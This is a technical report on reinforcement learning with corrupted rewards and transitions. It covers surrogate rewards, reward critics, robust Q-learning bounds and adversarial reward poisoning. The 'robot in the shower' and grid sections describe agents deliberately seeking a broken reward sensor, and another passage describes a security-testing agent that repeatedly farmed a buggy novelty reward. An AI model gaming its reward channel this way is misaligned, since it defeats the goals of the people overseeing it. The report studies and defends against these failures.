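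A programmer who checks only whether the Q-values have a plausible size can miss that the differences between good and bad long-term plans have shrunk, because the constant makes up for the lost value. For example, if every move gives a reward of 1 and γ = 0.95, the correct value of every state is 20. The more heavily discounted part of the formula contributes only 6.9, but the constant adds 13.1, so the values still come to 20.

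Unlike zero-mean reward noise, random next states change the average target, so more data only brings the agent's value estimates closer to the wrong values.

### Two loops

An agent might stand at a fork between two loops, each of which takes 11 steps and returns to the fork. The near loop gives a reward of 1 on its first step and nothing afterwards. The far loop gives a reward of 2, but only on its last step.

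Both loops end in the same place after the same number of steps, so future rewards are worth the same either way, and the agent only needs to compare a reward of 1 now with a reward of 2 discounted over ten steps. On clean data, the later reward is worth 2 × 0.95¹⁰ = 1.20, so the agent should take the far loop. When 10% of the next states in the data are scrambled, the later reward is worth 2 × 0.855¹⁰ = 0.42, so the agent takes the near loop.

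| Corruption rate ε | Effective discount factor | Value of the later reward | Loop chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.950 | 1.20 | far |
| 0.01 | 0.941 | 1.08 | far |
| 0.02 | 0.931 | 0.98 | near |
| 0.05 | 0.903 | 0.72 | near |
| 0.10 | 0.855 | 0.42 | near |

The agent's choice flips at a corruption rate of about 1.8%. In clean evaluation it would then collect 1 per loop instead of 2, even though more than 98% of its records were correct. These reward sizes make the options close in value; if the far loop gave a reward of 5, the agent would still prefer it at ε = 0.1. The harm from a given corruption rate depends on how far ahead the agent must look and how close its options are in value.

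A programmer who knows ε can compensate by setting the discount factor to γ/(1 − ε). At ε = 0.02, this raises it from 0.95 to 0.969, which restores the correct choice. At ε = 0.1, it would be 1.056, and Q-learning has no stable solution with a discount factor above 1.

Multi-step targets also help because they use fewer next states. The version of Rainbow that Rajan and colleagues tested adds four recorded rewards before it looks up a state's value. If the rewards are correct, only one false state in four enters the calculation, and the effective discount factor at ε = 0.1 rises from 0.855 to about 0.925. The later reward would be worth about 0.92, which is still slightly too low.

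### Where the calculation fails

Terminal states break the symmetry because an action that ends the episode doesn't receive the extra term γεV̄ that all other actions receive. Its Q target is the reward alone, so a false next state has no effect if the record still marks the episode as finished. Suppose the agent can stop now for a reward of 3 or continue, with no immediate reward, into a poor region worth 2, in a task where the average state is worth 20. With γ = 0.95, continuing is worth 1.9, so the agent should stop. With 10% scrambled next states, the target for continuing becomes 0.95 × (0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 20) = 3.61, so the agent continues. It overestimates poor regions because some of the records from them appear to lead somewhere good.

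The result holds even if the replacement states are not uniform, as long as they come from the same distribution for every record. If a broken sensor always reports the depot, V̄ becomes the value of the depot and the effective discount factor is still γ(1 − ε). MDP Playground's rule breaks this condition because it excludes the true next state, but the effect is harmless. Applied to the log of a task with eight states, the rule would multiply ε by 8/7 and lower the effective discount factor at ε = 0.1 from 0.855 to 0.841.

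Replacements that depend on the record can have very different effects. A common fault is a stale reading, in which the sensor repeats the current state. The extra term is then γε times the value of the state the agent is already in. The same algebra gives an effective discount factor of

$$\frac{\gamma(1-\varepsilon)}{1-\gamma\varepsilon}$$

which is 0.945 at γ = 0.95 and ε = 0.1. The later reward in the two loops keeps a value of 1.13, and the agent still chooses correctly. Uniform scrambling is therefore a poor imitation of a sensor that freezes now and then, because it does far more harm at the same rate. An attacker who picks each false state can do more harm still. And if the sensor fails only in some places, the agent becomes impatient only about plans that pass through them.

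The result is also weaker for neural networks. The derivation assumes a table with a separate entry for each state and action, and enough records for each entry to average over. A network shares its parameters among all states, so an error in one target also shifts the estimates for other states, and the extra term may not stay constant. In a small dataset, an action may appear only once in a given state, so the agent can't average out an error in that record.

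### A different task or a false description

The formula for the average target also holds when the environment really moves the agent to a random state with probability ε, provided that the reward depends only on the state and action. An agent that receives false reports of the next state could therefore learn the same Q-values as an agent that faces real transition noise, but those values would be correct only for the second agent.

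In the two loops, real jumps at a rate of 10% leave the agent only a 35% chance of making ten moves in a row without interruption. The jumps land in the same random places whichever loop the agent has chosen, so they favour neither. Even before discounting, a reward of 2 that the agent reaches undisturbed about a third of the time is worth less than a certain reward of 1. The near loop is therefore the better choice, and the smaller discount factor correctly accounts for the risk that a long plan will fail. When only the reports are false, the agent completes the far loop every time it tries, so the same caution halves its reward.

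An agent trained with real transition noise can thus learn the right policy for the noisy environment and still do badly in clean evaluation. It would take the near loop and earn half the possible reward once the tester removed the noise. But in the eight-state tests, the best policy was the same with and without noise, so clean evaluation could only favour the agents. A clean score directly measures the damage from false reports. For real transition noise, a tester also needs the best possible policy's score in the noisy environment, like the 75 out of 100 above, to separate poor learning from bad luck.

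## Rewards that are wrong in a regular way: confusion matrices and broken sensors

Unlike zero-mean Gaussian noise, many real faults have a pattern that averaging doesn't remove. A parcel detector may miss one delivery in five but, when nothing has arrived, report a delivery only one time in ten. A robot's reward sensor may fail in a single room. Such errors bias what the agent learns, but because they are regular, the agent can try to correct for them.

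### Rewards reported as other rewards

In *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, Wang, Liu and Li (2020) tested agents in tasks where the reward takes a few fixed levels and the agent sometimes receives the wrong one. The study first appeared in 2018, when most work on noisy rewards assumed errors with mean zero.

A confusion matrix C describes the fault. Its entry in row j and column k is the probability that the agent receives level k when the true reward is level j. With two levels, r₊ (high) and r₋ (low), the matrix is fully specified by e₊, the probability that the agent receives r₋ when the true reward is r₊, and e₋, the probability of the reverse error. In the sensor model of *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, the sensitivity is 1 − e₊ and the specificity is 1 − e₋.

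Suppose rewards are 1 or 0, and a true 1 is recorded as 0 with probability e₊ = 0.2, while a true 0 is recorded as 1 with probability e₋ = 0.1. In the agent's records, a true 1 averages 0.8 and a true 0 averages 0.1. Collecting more records does not correct these averages.

Wang and colleagues replace each received reward with a surrogate, a number chosen so that the average comes out right. Call the surrogates x for a received r₊ and y for a received r₋. They have to satisfy one equation for each true reward:

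$$(1-e_+)\,x + e_+\,y = r_+, \qquad e_-\,x + (1-e_-)\,y = r_-$$

Solving the pair gives

$$x = \frac{(1-e_-)\,r_+ - e_+\,r_-}{1-e_+-e_-}, \qquad y = \frac{(1-e_+)\,r_- - e_-\,r_+}{1-e_+-e_-}$$

In the example, x = 0.9/0.7 ≈ 1.286 and y = −0.1/0.7 ≈ −0.143. When the true reward is 1, the surrogates average 0.8 × 1.286 − 0.2 × 0.143 = 1. When it is 0, they average 0.1 × 1.286 − 0.9 × 0.143 = 0. With more than two levels, the same reasoning gives the surrogates as C⁻¹R, where R is the list of true levels. Wang and colleagues proved that Q-learning with these surrogates converges to the correct Q-values if the step size shrinks at a suitable rate.

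### When the correction changes the agent's choice

With rewards of 1 and 0, the surrogate is the received reward minus e₋, divided by 1 − e₊ − e₋. If that divisor is positive, the correction shifts and stretches the rewards but doesn't change which action is better. An agent in a task of fixed length would have found the same policy without the correction.

The shift matters when the agent can affect how long an episode lasts. In Cartpole, where every step earns a reward of 1, Wang and colleagues turned some of the rewards into −1. At a flip rate of 0.3, the average received reward is 0.4 per step, so the agent still gains by keeping the pole up. At 0.7, the average is −0.4, and the agent does best by dropping the pole as soon as possible. The surrogate rewards at 0.7 are 5.67 for a received 1 and −1 for a received −1, which average to the true reward of 1.

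With three or more reward levels, flips can also reverse the order of the actions. Suppose the levels are 0, 1 and 2, and the only fault is that a 2 arrives as a 0 with probability 0.6. An action that always earns 2 then averages 0.8, less than an action that always earns 1. Replacing each received 2 with a surrogate reward of 5 restores the average to 2.

### What the flips cost in samples

In the two-level example, a reward whose true value is always 1 reaches the learning algorithm as either 1.286 or −0.143, with a standard deviation of 0.57. Wang and colleagues proved an upper bound on the number of samples that grows with 1/det(C)², where det(C) is the determinant of the confusion matrix. For two levels, the determinant is 1 − e₊ − e₋. In the example it is 0.7, which makes the bound about twice as large as it would be without errors. If both error rates were 0.4, the bound would be 25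 times as large.

If both rates are 0.5, the received rewards carry no information and the formula divides by zero. If both are above 0.5, the rewards are informative again. A source that is wrong 70% of the time is as informative as one that is wrong 30% of the time, if the agent knows which one it has.

The bound can be far too loose for larger matrices. Wang and colleagues used 17 levels in Pendulum, a task in which the agent swings a pendulum upright. If the flips swap the levels in pairs at a rate of 0.3, det(C) is 0.4⁸ and the bound grows by a factor of more than two million. But each swap involves only two levels, and undoing it multiplies the variance of the received reward by only about six.

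### Learning the matrix from the records

The error rates are rarely known, so Wang and colleagues estimate them from the rewards received for each state and action. They treat the most common value as the true reward and the other values as errors. If the delivery robot's log for driving forward from the corridor held 80 rewards of −1 and 20 of 10, the method would treat −1 as the true reward and estimate a 0.2 chance of a −1 arriving as a 10. The algorithm pools these counts over all states and actions and updates the estimate as records accumulate.

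The method works only if the true reward for a given state and action never varies, because a move that really did earn 10 one time in five would look the same in the log as one whose reward was corrupted to 10 that often. It also requires repeated visits to the same state, so Wang and colleagues divided Cartpole's continuous readings into 80 cells and Pendulum's into 16,000. In Atari games, where the same image may never recur, they treated 32 neighbouring frames as one state.

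The algorithm discards old rewards, so its estimate can follow a changing fault. In a small test task, Wang and colleagues changed the error rates three times over 70,000 steps, and the algorithm adjusted each time.

### Results on Cartpole and Atari

The Cartpole scores below are averages over the last 30 episodes, and the maximum score is 200. "Averaged" means the agent learned from a running mean of the received rewards, a simple version of the reward predictor that Romoff and colleagues proposed.

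| Flip rate | Algorithm | Received rewards | Averaged | Surrogates, known matrix | Surrogates, estimated matrix | Estimated and averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Q-learning | 170.0 | 173.5 | 165.8 | 181.9 | 184.5 |
| 0.1 | DQN | 187.2 | 181.9 | 200.0 | 200.0 | 199.3 |
| 0.3 | Q-learning | 134.9 | 140.4 | 149.3 | 161.1 | 161.6 |
| 0.3 | DQN | 173.4 | 182.7 | 175.3 | 186.7 | 188.4 |
| 0.7 | Q-learning | 56.6 | 71.1 | 177.6 | 172.1 | 182.3 |
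| 0.7 | DQN | 17.2 | 15.6 | 185.8 | 189.3 | 195.9 |

Performance collapses between noise rates of 0.3 and 0.7, as expected, because the average reward changes sign in that range. Averaging did not help DQN at 0.7, because DQN learned the mean of the wrong rewards. It helped a little once surrogate rewards had removed the bias. Most of the smaller differences could be due to chance, since each score comes from about three runs.

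The scores for the estimated matrix at a noise rate of 0.7 are puzzling. Seven in ten received rewards are −1 at that rate, so a majority vote should pick −1 as the true reward and the correction should fail. Yet DQN scored 189.3. The implementation may have relied on the fact that Cartpole's true reward is always 1, which would make the result less impressive.

For the Atari tests, Wang and colleagues trained PPO on rewards of 0 and 1.

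| Game | Received, 0.3 | Known matrix, 0.3 | Estimated matrix, 0.3 | Received, 0.7 | Known matrix, 0.7 | Estimated matrix, 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 538 | 1,669 | 1,543 | 495 | 1,806 | 1,618 |
| Carnival | 920 | 4,220 | 4,094 | 380 | 4,089 | 4,529 |
| Phoenix | 2,600 | 4,172 | 2,589 | 127 | 4,970 | 2,792 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 1,110 | 1,470 | 1,591 | 492 | 1,448 | 1,917 |
| Seaquest | 409 | 728 | 262 | 0 | 493 | 329 |

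Wang and colleagues report an average improvement of 80.8% for the estimated confusion matrix at a noise rate of 0.3. That figure compares the sums of the five games' raw scores, so games with large scores dominate it. Carnival accounts for about 70% of the gain, while Phoenix did not improve and Seaquest got worse. At a noise rate of 0.7, the benefit is clear in every game. If the flips are symmetric, an agent at that rate receives a 1 on 30% of the steps where it scores a point and 70% of the steps where it doesn't, so without the correction it learns to avoid scoring.

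### The Distributional Reward Critic

The surrogate method works with a short list of reward levels and a small set of states. Romoff and colleagues' predictor handles continuous rewards, but it fails when the fault changes which policy is best. *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (Chen, Zhu and Perrault, 2025) aims to avoid both methods' restrictions without requiring advance knowledge of the fault.

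Dividing the reward range into equal intervals extends the confusion matrix to continuous rewards. The fault moves a reward to another interval but keeps its position within the interval. With a range of 0 to 10 and five intervals, a true reward of 3.4 lies in the second interval. If the fault moves it to the fifth, three intervals up, the agent receives 9.4.

The critic is a neural network that takes the state, action and next state and predicts how likely the received reward is to fall in each interval. The algorithm treats the most likely interval as the true one and shifts the received reward into that interval. In the example, most rewards for that transition fall in the second interval, so the algorithm subtracts three interval widths from 9.4 and recovers 3.4 exactly. Because the network generalises across similar transitions, the agent doesn't have to visit the same state repeatedly.

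If the critic's intervals don't match the fault's, the correction is slightly off. For example, a critic with four intervals of width 2.5 instead of five of width 2 would turn 9.4 into 4.4. A second version, the General Distributional Reward Critic, therefore trains several critics with different numbers of intervals and compares their prediction errors. The error rises as the intervals get finer, because the critic has more outcomes to tell apart, then roughly levels off once the number of intervals matches the fault's. The method uses the critics' errors as votes to estimate that number.

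Two details of the training made a large difference. An ordinary classifier penalizes all wrong intervals equally and tends to ignore rare high rewards early in training. Chen and colleagues give more weight to predictions that miss by many intervals, which raised the average return on the simulated robot HalfCheetah from 852 to 2,127. The general version also estimates the reward range, using only the latest 20 rounds of training. On HalfCheetah with clean rewards, using all past rewards instead lowered the return from 2,698 to 1,668, because poor early rewards kept the estimated range too low.

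The main test covered four MuJoCo robots with 6, 10 or 16 intervals and corruption rates of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, for a total of 48 settings with 50 seeds each. Each version of the critic had the best return or came within 5% of it in 44 settings, while the best competing method did so in 11 or 12. Surrogates computed from the true confusion matrix did worse than plain PPO on two of the robots. Chen and colleagues suggest that this is partly because a surrogate depends only on the received reward, not on the transition that produced it.

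In all 48 settings, however, the corrupted rewards are spread randomly across the wrong intervals. Even at a corruption rate of 0.7 with six intervals, the true interval receives 30% of the rewards and each wrong one only 14%, so the most common interval is still the right one. None of the settings included a fault that sends 60% of a transition's rewards to the same wrong interval, which would make the critic change accurate rewards to wrong ones.

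Chen and colleagues also tried three kinds of continuous noise. The general version was best or nearly best in 10 of 12 cases, compared with 7 for the reward predictor. Plain PPO performed surprisingly well. Its average return on the Hopper robot was 2,699 with Gaussian noise of σ between 1 and 2, whereas Romoff and colleagues measured 844 at σ = 0.4. These results can't both reflect a general property of PPO, so the implementation or training length must matter a great deal.

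### The robot in the shower

If the confusion matrix is the same in every state, the reward channel is equally unreliable wherever the agent goes. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) instead studies errors that depend on the agent's state. In its example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then gives the maximum reward.

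Their model, the corrupt reward Markov decision process, adds a corruption function to the usual states, actions, transitions and rewards. If Ṙ(s) is the true reward in state s, the agent observes

$$\hat R(s) = C_s\big(\dot R(s)\big)$$

where C_s can differ from state to state. In a healthy state it returns the true reward unchanged. In the shower it returns 1 whatever the true reward is. The goal is a high total of Ṙ, which the agent never sees directly.

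Surrogate rewards can't correct this. Wang and colleagues allow each state its own confusion matrix, but the shower's matrix would have two identical rows, because true rewards of 0 and 1 are both received as 1. Its determinant is therefore zero, and no function of the received reward can recover the true one.

### Why an agent seeks out the fault

Reinforcement learning maximises the recorded reward. Suppose cleaning the kitchen earns 0.9 per step, and the sensor reads 1 per step in the shower. With γ = 0.9, staying in the shower forever is worth 10 and cleaning forever is worth 9. Q-learning that works perfectly will choose the shower, and further training only makes that choice more reliable.

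Everitt and colleagues showed this on a grid of 25 tiles. An ordinary tile gives a reward of 0.1, a goal tile gives 0.9, and one corrupt tile has an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. With one goal tile, Q-learning averaged an observed reward of 0.923 and a true reward of 0.009 after a million steps. The agent spent more than 90% of its time on the corrupt tile.

Independent noise can't produce this result, because no action gives the agent more of it. If a tester instead replaced the reward with 1 on a random 4% of steps, a goal tile would average 0.904 and an ordinary tile 0.136, so the agent would still head for the goal. In bsuite and MDP Playground, the tester fixes the amount of reward noise in advance, but when the fault is tied to a place, the agent's choices determine how much of its data is false. An algorithm can therefore pass every test with Gaussian noise or random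 flips and still choose the shower, where the reward is false.

The true score has to come from outside the agent's reward channel. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a suite of test environments, scores agents with a performance function they can't see. A clean test of the house robot would reveal the problem at once, but only if the tester had included a faulty shower during training.

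Faults tied to actions have the same effect, and they occur in working software. *The Fly That Stopped* (2026) describes an automated security-testing agent that earned a reward for trying something new. Some of its tools recorded an empty web address, so the software did not recognise repeats and gave the novelty reward each time the agent reran the same tool. The scanner also had a rate limiter that returned artificial error messages. These looked like failures of the target, so the agent learned to avoid places where nothing was wrong. A falsely low reward can be hard to discover, because an agent that avoids a state stops collecting the records that would show the mistake.

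### Why no agent can solve the general problem

Everitt and colleagues proved that even a smarter agent can't, in general, notice that the shower is suspicious. If any true rewards and any corruption are possible, every policy's worst-case regret, measured in true rewards, is at least half that of the worst policy.

The proof pairs each possible world with a mirror world, where the true reward of every state is 1 − Ṙ(s) and the corruption function undoes this reversal before applying the original corruption. The agent observes the same rewards in both worlds, so it behaves the same way. If it collects a true total of G over t steps in the original world, it collects t − G in the mirror world.

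Let M and m be the highest and lowest totals that any policy can reach in the first world. The best total in the mirror world is then t − m, and the two regrets add up to

$$(M - G) + \big((t-m) - (t-G)\big) = M - m$$

Any agent must lose at least (M − m)/2 in one of the two worlds, where M and m are the rewards that the best and worst policies collect. For example, if the best policy collects 90 and the worst collects 10, the agent must lose at least 40 in one of them. The robot cannot tell from the rewards alone whether the shower reward is false and baking cakes is worthwhile, or the cake reward is false and its owner wants it to shower.

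Assuming that faults are rare doesn't help enough. Everitt and colleagues considered easy environments in which the agent can reach any state and stay there, most states give good rewards, and only two are corrupt. In the worst case, an agent that treats the observed reward as evidence about the true reward, instead of as the goal, still did as badly as an ordinary one. This is because the state it ends up preferring may be one of the two corrupt ones.

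### Giving the agent richer data

An ordinary agent learns a state's reward only by being in that state, so it has no other reading to check a faulty sensor against. One remedy that Everitt and colleagues propose is to let the agent learn about a state while it is in a different one. The robot could ask a person in the kitchen whether showering is useful.

They show that if at most q states are corrupt, the agent can learn a state's true reward by observing it from a state known to be safe, or from more than 2q different states. In the second case, at most q of the observations are false, so the majority is right. Majority voting suits faults that depend on where the agent is. If the person in the kitchen is wrong about showers, the agent will hear the same mistake from every room, and a majority vote won't correct it.

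Everitt and colleagues expected that occasional careful evaluations by a supervisor would meet these conditions, and that stories from which an agent could learn human values would too. They were less sure about learning from a person's actions, because what people do in one state often reveals little about distant states.

The agent also has to interpret the extra data correctly. *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (Nik Khah, 2026) tested this with language models. The models read the log of a game with two buttons, one of which pays a point. After four rounds, the payouts may have swapped, the scorekeeper may have started reporting the opposite of every result, or both or neither may have happened. A verified record of one round's true result is enough to show whether the scorekeeper is honest.

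A model with 72 billion parameters caught every lying scorekeeper, but it also called honest scorekeepers liars 38% of the time when nothing had changed and 58% of the time when the payouts had swapped. The 38% figure is more reliable, because the model sometimes misread the swapped-payout case even when the prompt included the answer. The model's accuracy on honest scorekeepers also fell by about 33 percentage points when the record was for the sixth round instead of the fifth, although the two rounds are equally informative. Nik Khah used older open-weight models and had them answer with a single letter and no written reasoning, so current models that reason before answering may do much better.

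### Less extreme optimisation

When no second source of information exists, an agent can protect itself by not always seeking the highest observed reward. Everitt and colleagues studied quantilisation, in which the agent picks a state at random from those whose observed reward exceeds a threshold δ, then stays in it. If the shower is one of many places with a high observed reward, the robot will probably end up somewhere else.

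Suppose there are N states, at most q are corrupt, and at least a fraction 1 − δ of them show a reward of δ or more. Then at least (1 − δ)N states pass the threshold. In the worst case the corrupt ones are worth nothing, so the expected true reward per step is at least

$$\delta\left(1 - \frac{q}{(1-\delta)N}\right)$$

The best threshold is δ = 1 − √(q/N), which guarantees (1 − √(q/N))². With one corrupt state in a thousand, the guarantee is about 0.94 out of 1.

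The grid experiment didn't meet the condition, because most tiles gave a reward of only 0.1. The table shows the average true reward over 100 runs. The last row was calculated for this report from the rule that the agent chooses evenly among the goal tiles and the corrupt tile.

| Agent | 1 goal tile | 2 goal tiles | 4 goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.035 | 0.074 | 0.111 |
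| Quantilising, δ = 0.2 | 0.378 | 0.594 | 0.738 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.5 | 0.133 | 0.621 | 0.666 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.8 | 0.049 | 0.504 | 0.765 |
| Even choice, calculated | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.72 |

Quantilisation clearly helped when good tiles outnumbered the corrupt one. Runs varied widely because an agent that picks the corrupt tile stays on it. Softmax Q-learning, which chooses randomly but favours actions with high Q-values, gained little, so randomness alone isn't enough.

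The results for one goal tile don't fit the rule. All three thresholds lie between 0.1 and 0.9, so all three agents should pick from the same two tiles and average about 0.45. The agent with δ = 0.8 scored 0.049, far too low to be chance over 100 runs. Something in the implementation must have favoured the corrupt tile, perhaps because some agents chose before they had found the goal.

In most tasks an agent can't earn rewards by standing still, so it would have to choose among whole policies. Everitt and colleagues defined an agent that does this but called it unsuitable for practical use, because it first has to estimate the value of every possible policy.

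### Detecting corrupt states

Another approach assumes that nearby states have similar true rewards, so a sudden jump suggests a fault. Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues (2019) turned this into an algorithm in *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes*. It needs a distance d(x, y) that is never smaller than the difference between the true rewards of states x and y.

The algorithm counts how often each state violates this rule when compared with the others. A corrupt state violates it with many uncorrupted states, which violate it only with corrupt ones. Starting with the state that has the most violations, the algorithm marks states as corrupt until no violations remain among the rest. It then replaces each suspicious reward with the lowest value consistent with the trusted states, so the agent has no incentive to seek out the corrupt ones.

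Mancuso and colleagues tested PPO on a five-by-five grid where rewards rise from 6 near the start to 10 at the goal. Two corners show a reward of 11 but are really worth 6. A tile next to the corner is worth 7, so the corner's true reward should lie between 6 and 8. The algorithm marks the corner as corrupt and uses 6.

| Agent | Observed reward | True reward | Episodes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
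| PPO with corrupt rewards | 73 | 48 | 5,421 |
| PPO with true rewards | 64 | 64 | 31,410 |
| PPO with the detector and corrupt rewards | 64 | 64 | 57,000 |

The ordinary agent settled on the wrong policy in about a sixth of the time it takes to learn the right one, so fast, stable training was a bad sign here. The detector recovered the full true reward with 1.8 times as many episodes as an agent that saw the true rewards. It also succeeded on a second grid with four corrupt tiles, some of which the best route had to cross, but needed about twice as many episodes.

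The method needs a suitable measure of distance, which a programmer has to supply. If distance meant the number of moves, the method would fail on the delivery robot. The lobby is worth −1 and the door 10, so the jump of 11 in one move would make the real delivery look like a broken sensor. The method would also miss a fault that raised rewards gradually over several rooms. It relies on the agent knowing which state it is in, as do the remedies of Everitt and colleagues, who left open what happens when that information is false too.

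## Q-learning when some rewards and next states are arbitrary

An adversary has no reason to follow a fixed confusion matrix or to limit false rewards to one room. In their 2026 work on Q-learning, Maity and Mitra therefore assume nothing about the false values except how often they occur. At each step the agent correctly observes its state s and its action a, then receives

$$\tilde r = \begin{cases} r & \text{with probability } 1-\varepsilon_R \\ z & \text{with probability } \varepsilon_R \end{cases} \qquad\quad \tilde s' = \begin{cases} s' & \text{with probability } 1-\varepsilon_S \\ u & \text{with probability } \varepsilon_S \end{cases}$$

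The adversary can set z to any number, however large, and u to any state in the task. It can base both choices on everything that has happened so far. This is Huber contamination, applied separately to rewards and next states. The environment still transitions normally.

The adversary chooses what to report on the steps it can attack, but those steps are picked at random, independently of earlier steps. True rewards may also be noisy and need only have finite variance, so a rare, very large reward can be genuine and look exactly like an attack.

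### How one false state spreads

In the delivery robot's log, a false next state lowered one Q target from 8 to 4.58. Later updates spread the error to other entries in the table. The example below starts from correct Q-values and uses γ = 0.9 and a step size of 0.5. Three true records follow the false one.

| Record | Correct target | Target used | New Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| corridor, forward, −1, **depot** (false) | 8 | 4.58 | 6.29 |
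| lobby, back, −1, corridor | 6.2 | 4.66 | 5.43 |
| depot, forward, −1, corridor | 6.2 | 4.66 | 5.43 |
| corridor, back, −1, depot | 4.58 | 3.89 | 4.23 |

One false state has made four Q-values wrong. Accurate records of driving forward from the corridor will gradually correct the first value and then the others, but new errors will keep occurring at rate ε.

A false next state can only bring in a value that is already in the Q-table, whereas a false reward can put a number of any size there. An adversary can combine the two by reporting a reward of a million for a useless action in the depot, then naming the depot as the next state at every opportunity.

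A low corruption rate gives little protection by itself. In *Adversarially-Robust TD Learning with Markovian Data*, Maity and Mitra (2025) proved that an adversary who corrupts any nonzero fraction of the rewards can make ordinary temporal-difference (TD) learning converge to any values it can represent. TD learning here estimates the value of each state under a fixed policy rather than looking for the best policy. For example, if a state's true reward is −1 and the adversary controls one report in a thousand, the adversary can raise the average recorded reward to 5 by reporting 5,999 each time.

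### Averages that resist outliers

The average of nine rewards of 1 and one reward of 1,000 is 100.9. A trimmed mean discards a fixed share of the values at each end before averaging. Dropping the highest and lowest of these ten rewards leaves eight rewards of 1, which average 1.

When the true rewards are noisy, the trimmed mean is slightly off. Suppose the nine true rewards are 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3, which average 1. With the false reward of 1,000 included, the plain average is again 100.9, and the trimmed mean is 1.04. The trimmed mean is a little high because trimming removes the lowest true reward, 0.7, along with the false 1,000. It would still be 1.04 if the false reward were a million.

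Maity and Mitra's version splits the rewards into two halves and uses the first to set a lower and an upper cutoff. In the second half, it moves any value beyond a cutoff to that cutoff, then averages all the values. The share of values beyond each cutoff depends on the corruption rate ε. With the paper's constants, this share is at least 12ε, so the two cutoffs meet when ε reaches about 4%, even though the corruption model allows any rate below 50%.

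### One update per batch

Ordinary Q-learning changes its table after every record, so each false record takes effect at once. BR-Async-Q, the algorithm that Maity and Mitra propose, divides a run of T steps into K batches and updates the table only at the end of each one:

1. During the batch, it keeps the table fixed and sorts the records by state and action. For each record it stores the reported reward and the value of the best action in the reported next state.
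2. For each state and action, it computes the trimmed mean of the rewards. It then limits the result to a range [−G, G], where G is the largest possible mean reward plus an allowance for estimation error. This guards against the rare batches in which trimming fails.
3. It clips the stored next-state values to a range [−B, B], where B is proportional to 1/(1 − γ), and averages them.
4. It adds γ times that average to the reward estimate, and moves the Q-value about halfway to the resulting target.

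A run of a million steps at γ = 0.9 would have 277 batches of about 3,600 steps. If a state-action pair doesn't occur in a batch, the algorithm sets both of its estimates to zero, so the batches must be long enough to make this unlikely.

Suppose one batch contains ten records of the robot driving forward from the corridor. Nine are true, and the tenth has a reward of 1,000 and the depot as the next state. Trimming brings the reward estimate back to −1. The next-state values are nine 10s and one 6.2, which average 9.62, so the target is −1 + 0.9 × 9.62 = 7.66 instead of 8. Ordinary Q-learning would use a target of about 1,006 for the tenth record.

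The false reward is gone from the estimate, but the false next state is still in the average. The clipping in step 3 has no effect, because limiting the rewards in step 2 already keeps every Q-value within [−B, B]. BR-Async-Q takes a plain average of the next-state values and relies on none of them being very large.

### The error bound

Let Q* be the table of correct Q-values and Q_K the agent's table after the last batch. Maity and Mitra proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the largest error in the table satisfies

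$$\|Q_K - Q^*\|_\infty \;\le\; \frac{\|Q_0 - Q^*\|_\infty}{T} \;+\; O\!\left(\frac{\tilde\sigma}{(1-\gamma)^{5/2}}\sqrt{\frac{\log T\,\log(T|S||A|/\delta)}{\lambda_{\min}T}}\right) \;+\; \max\left\{O\!\left(\frac{\tilde\sigma\,\varepsilon_S}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right),\; O\!\left(\frac{\bar\sigma\sqrt{\varepsilon_R}}{1-\gamma}\right)\right\}$$

Here |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and λ_min is the fraction of steps the agent spends on its least-visited state-action pair. The rewards have a standard deviation of at most σ̄, and σ̃ is the larger of σ̄ and the limit on the mean reward. The O notation hides constant factors, so the bound shows how the error scales but not its exact size.

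The first term is the error left over from the starting table. The second is ordinary sampling error, which roughly halves when the run is four times as long. The last term comes from corruption, and no amount of data removes it. It depends on how often the reports are false but not on how far they are from the truth.

The corruption term follows from a short calculation. If each batch estimates the targets to within Δ, the table's error e_k changes according to

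$$e_{k+1} \le \big(1-\alpha(1-\gamma)\big)\,e_k + \alpha\Delta$$

and settles at or below Δ/(1 − γ). False rewards contribute about σ̄√ε_R to Δ. Next-state values can be as large as σ̃/(1 − γ), up to a constant, so a false fraction ε_S contributes about ε_S σ̃/(1 − γ). Dividing by 1 − γ once more gives the square in the bound.

That square matters in tasks with long horizons. Suppose a machine earns a reward of 1 per step while it works and 0 once it is broken, and that it never breaks in normal use. With γ = 0.99, the working state is worth 100. If an adversary falsely reports a breakdown in 1% of the records, BR-Async-Q estimates the working state's value as 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.99), or about 50. With γ = 0.9, the same attack only lowers the value from 10 to 9.2. The effective discount factor is γ(1 − ε), as it was with uniform scrambling.

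### Why heavy-tailed rewards cost √ε

If rewards have a standard deviation of at most ρ, a reward that occurs with probability ε can be as large as about ρ/√ε and so contribute about ε × ρ/√ε = ρ√ε to the mean. An agent that cannot distinguish this rare reward from a corrupted one cannot determine whether to include it in its estimate of the mean.

Maity and Mitra turned this into a proof using two tasks, each with one state and one action. The table shows the case where ε = 0.01, ρ = 1 and γ = 0.9.

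| | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True rewards | 10 on 0.25% of steps, otherwise 0 | −10 on 0.25% of steps, otherwise 0 |
| True mean reward | 0.025 | −0.025 |
| True value of the state | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Recorded rewards | 10 on 0.5%, −10 on 0.5%, otherwise 0 | 10 on 0.5%, −10 on 0.5%, otherwise 0 |

The adversary controls 1% of the reports and chooses false rewards that make the two tasks' records statistically identical, so more data cannot help. An agent that answers 0 is wrong by 0.25 in both tasks, and any other answer is wrong by more than that in one of them. This resembles Everitt and colleagues' mirror-worlds argument, except that here the unavoidable error shrinks as corruption becomes rarer.

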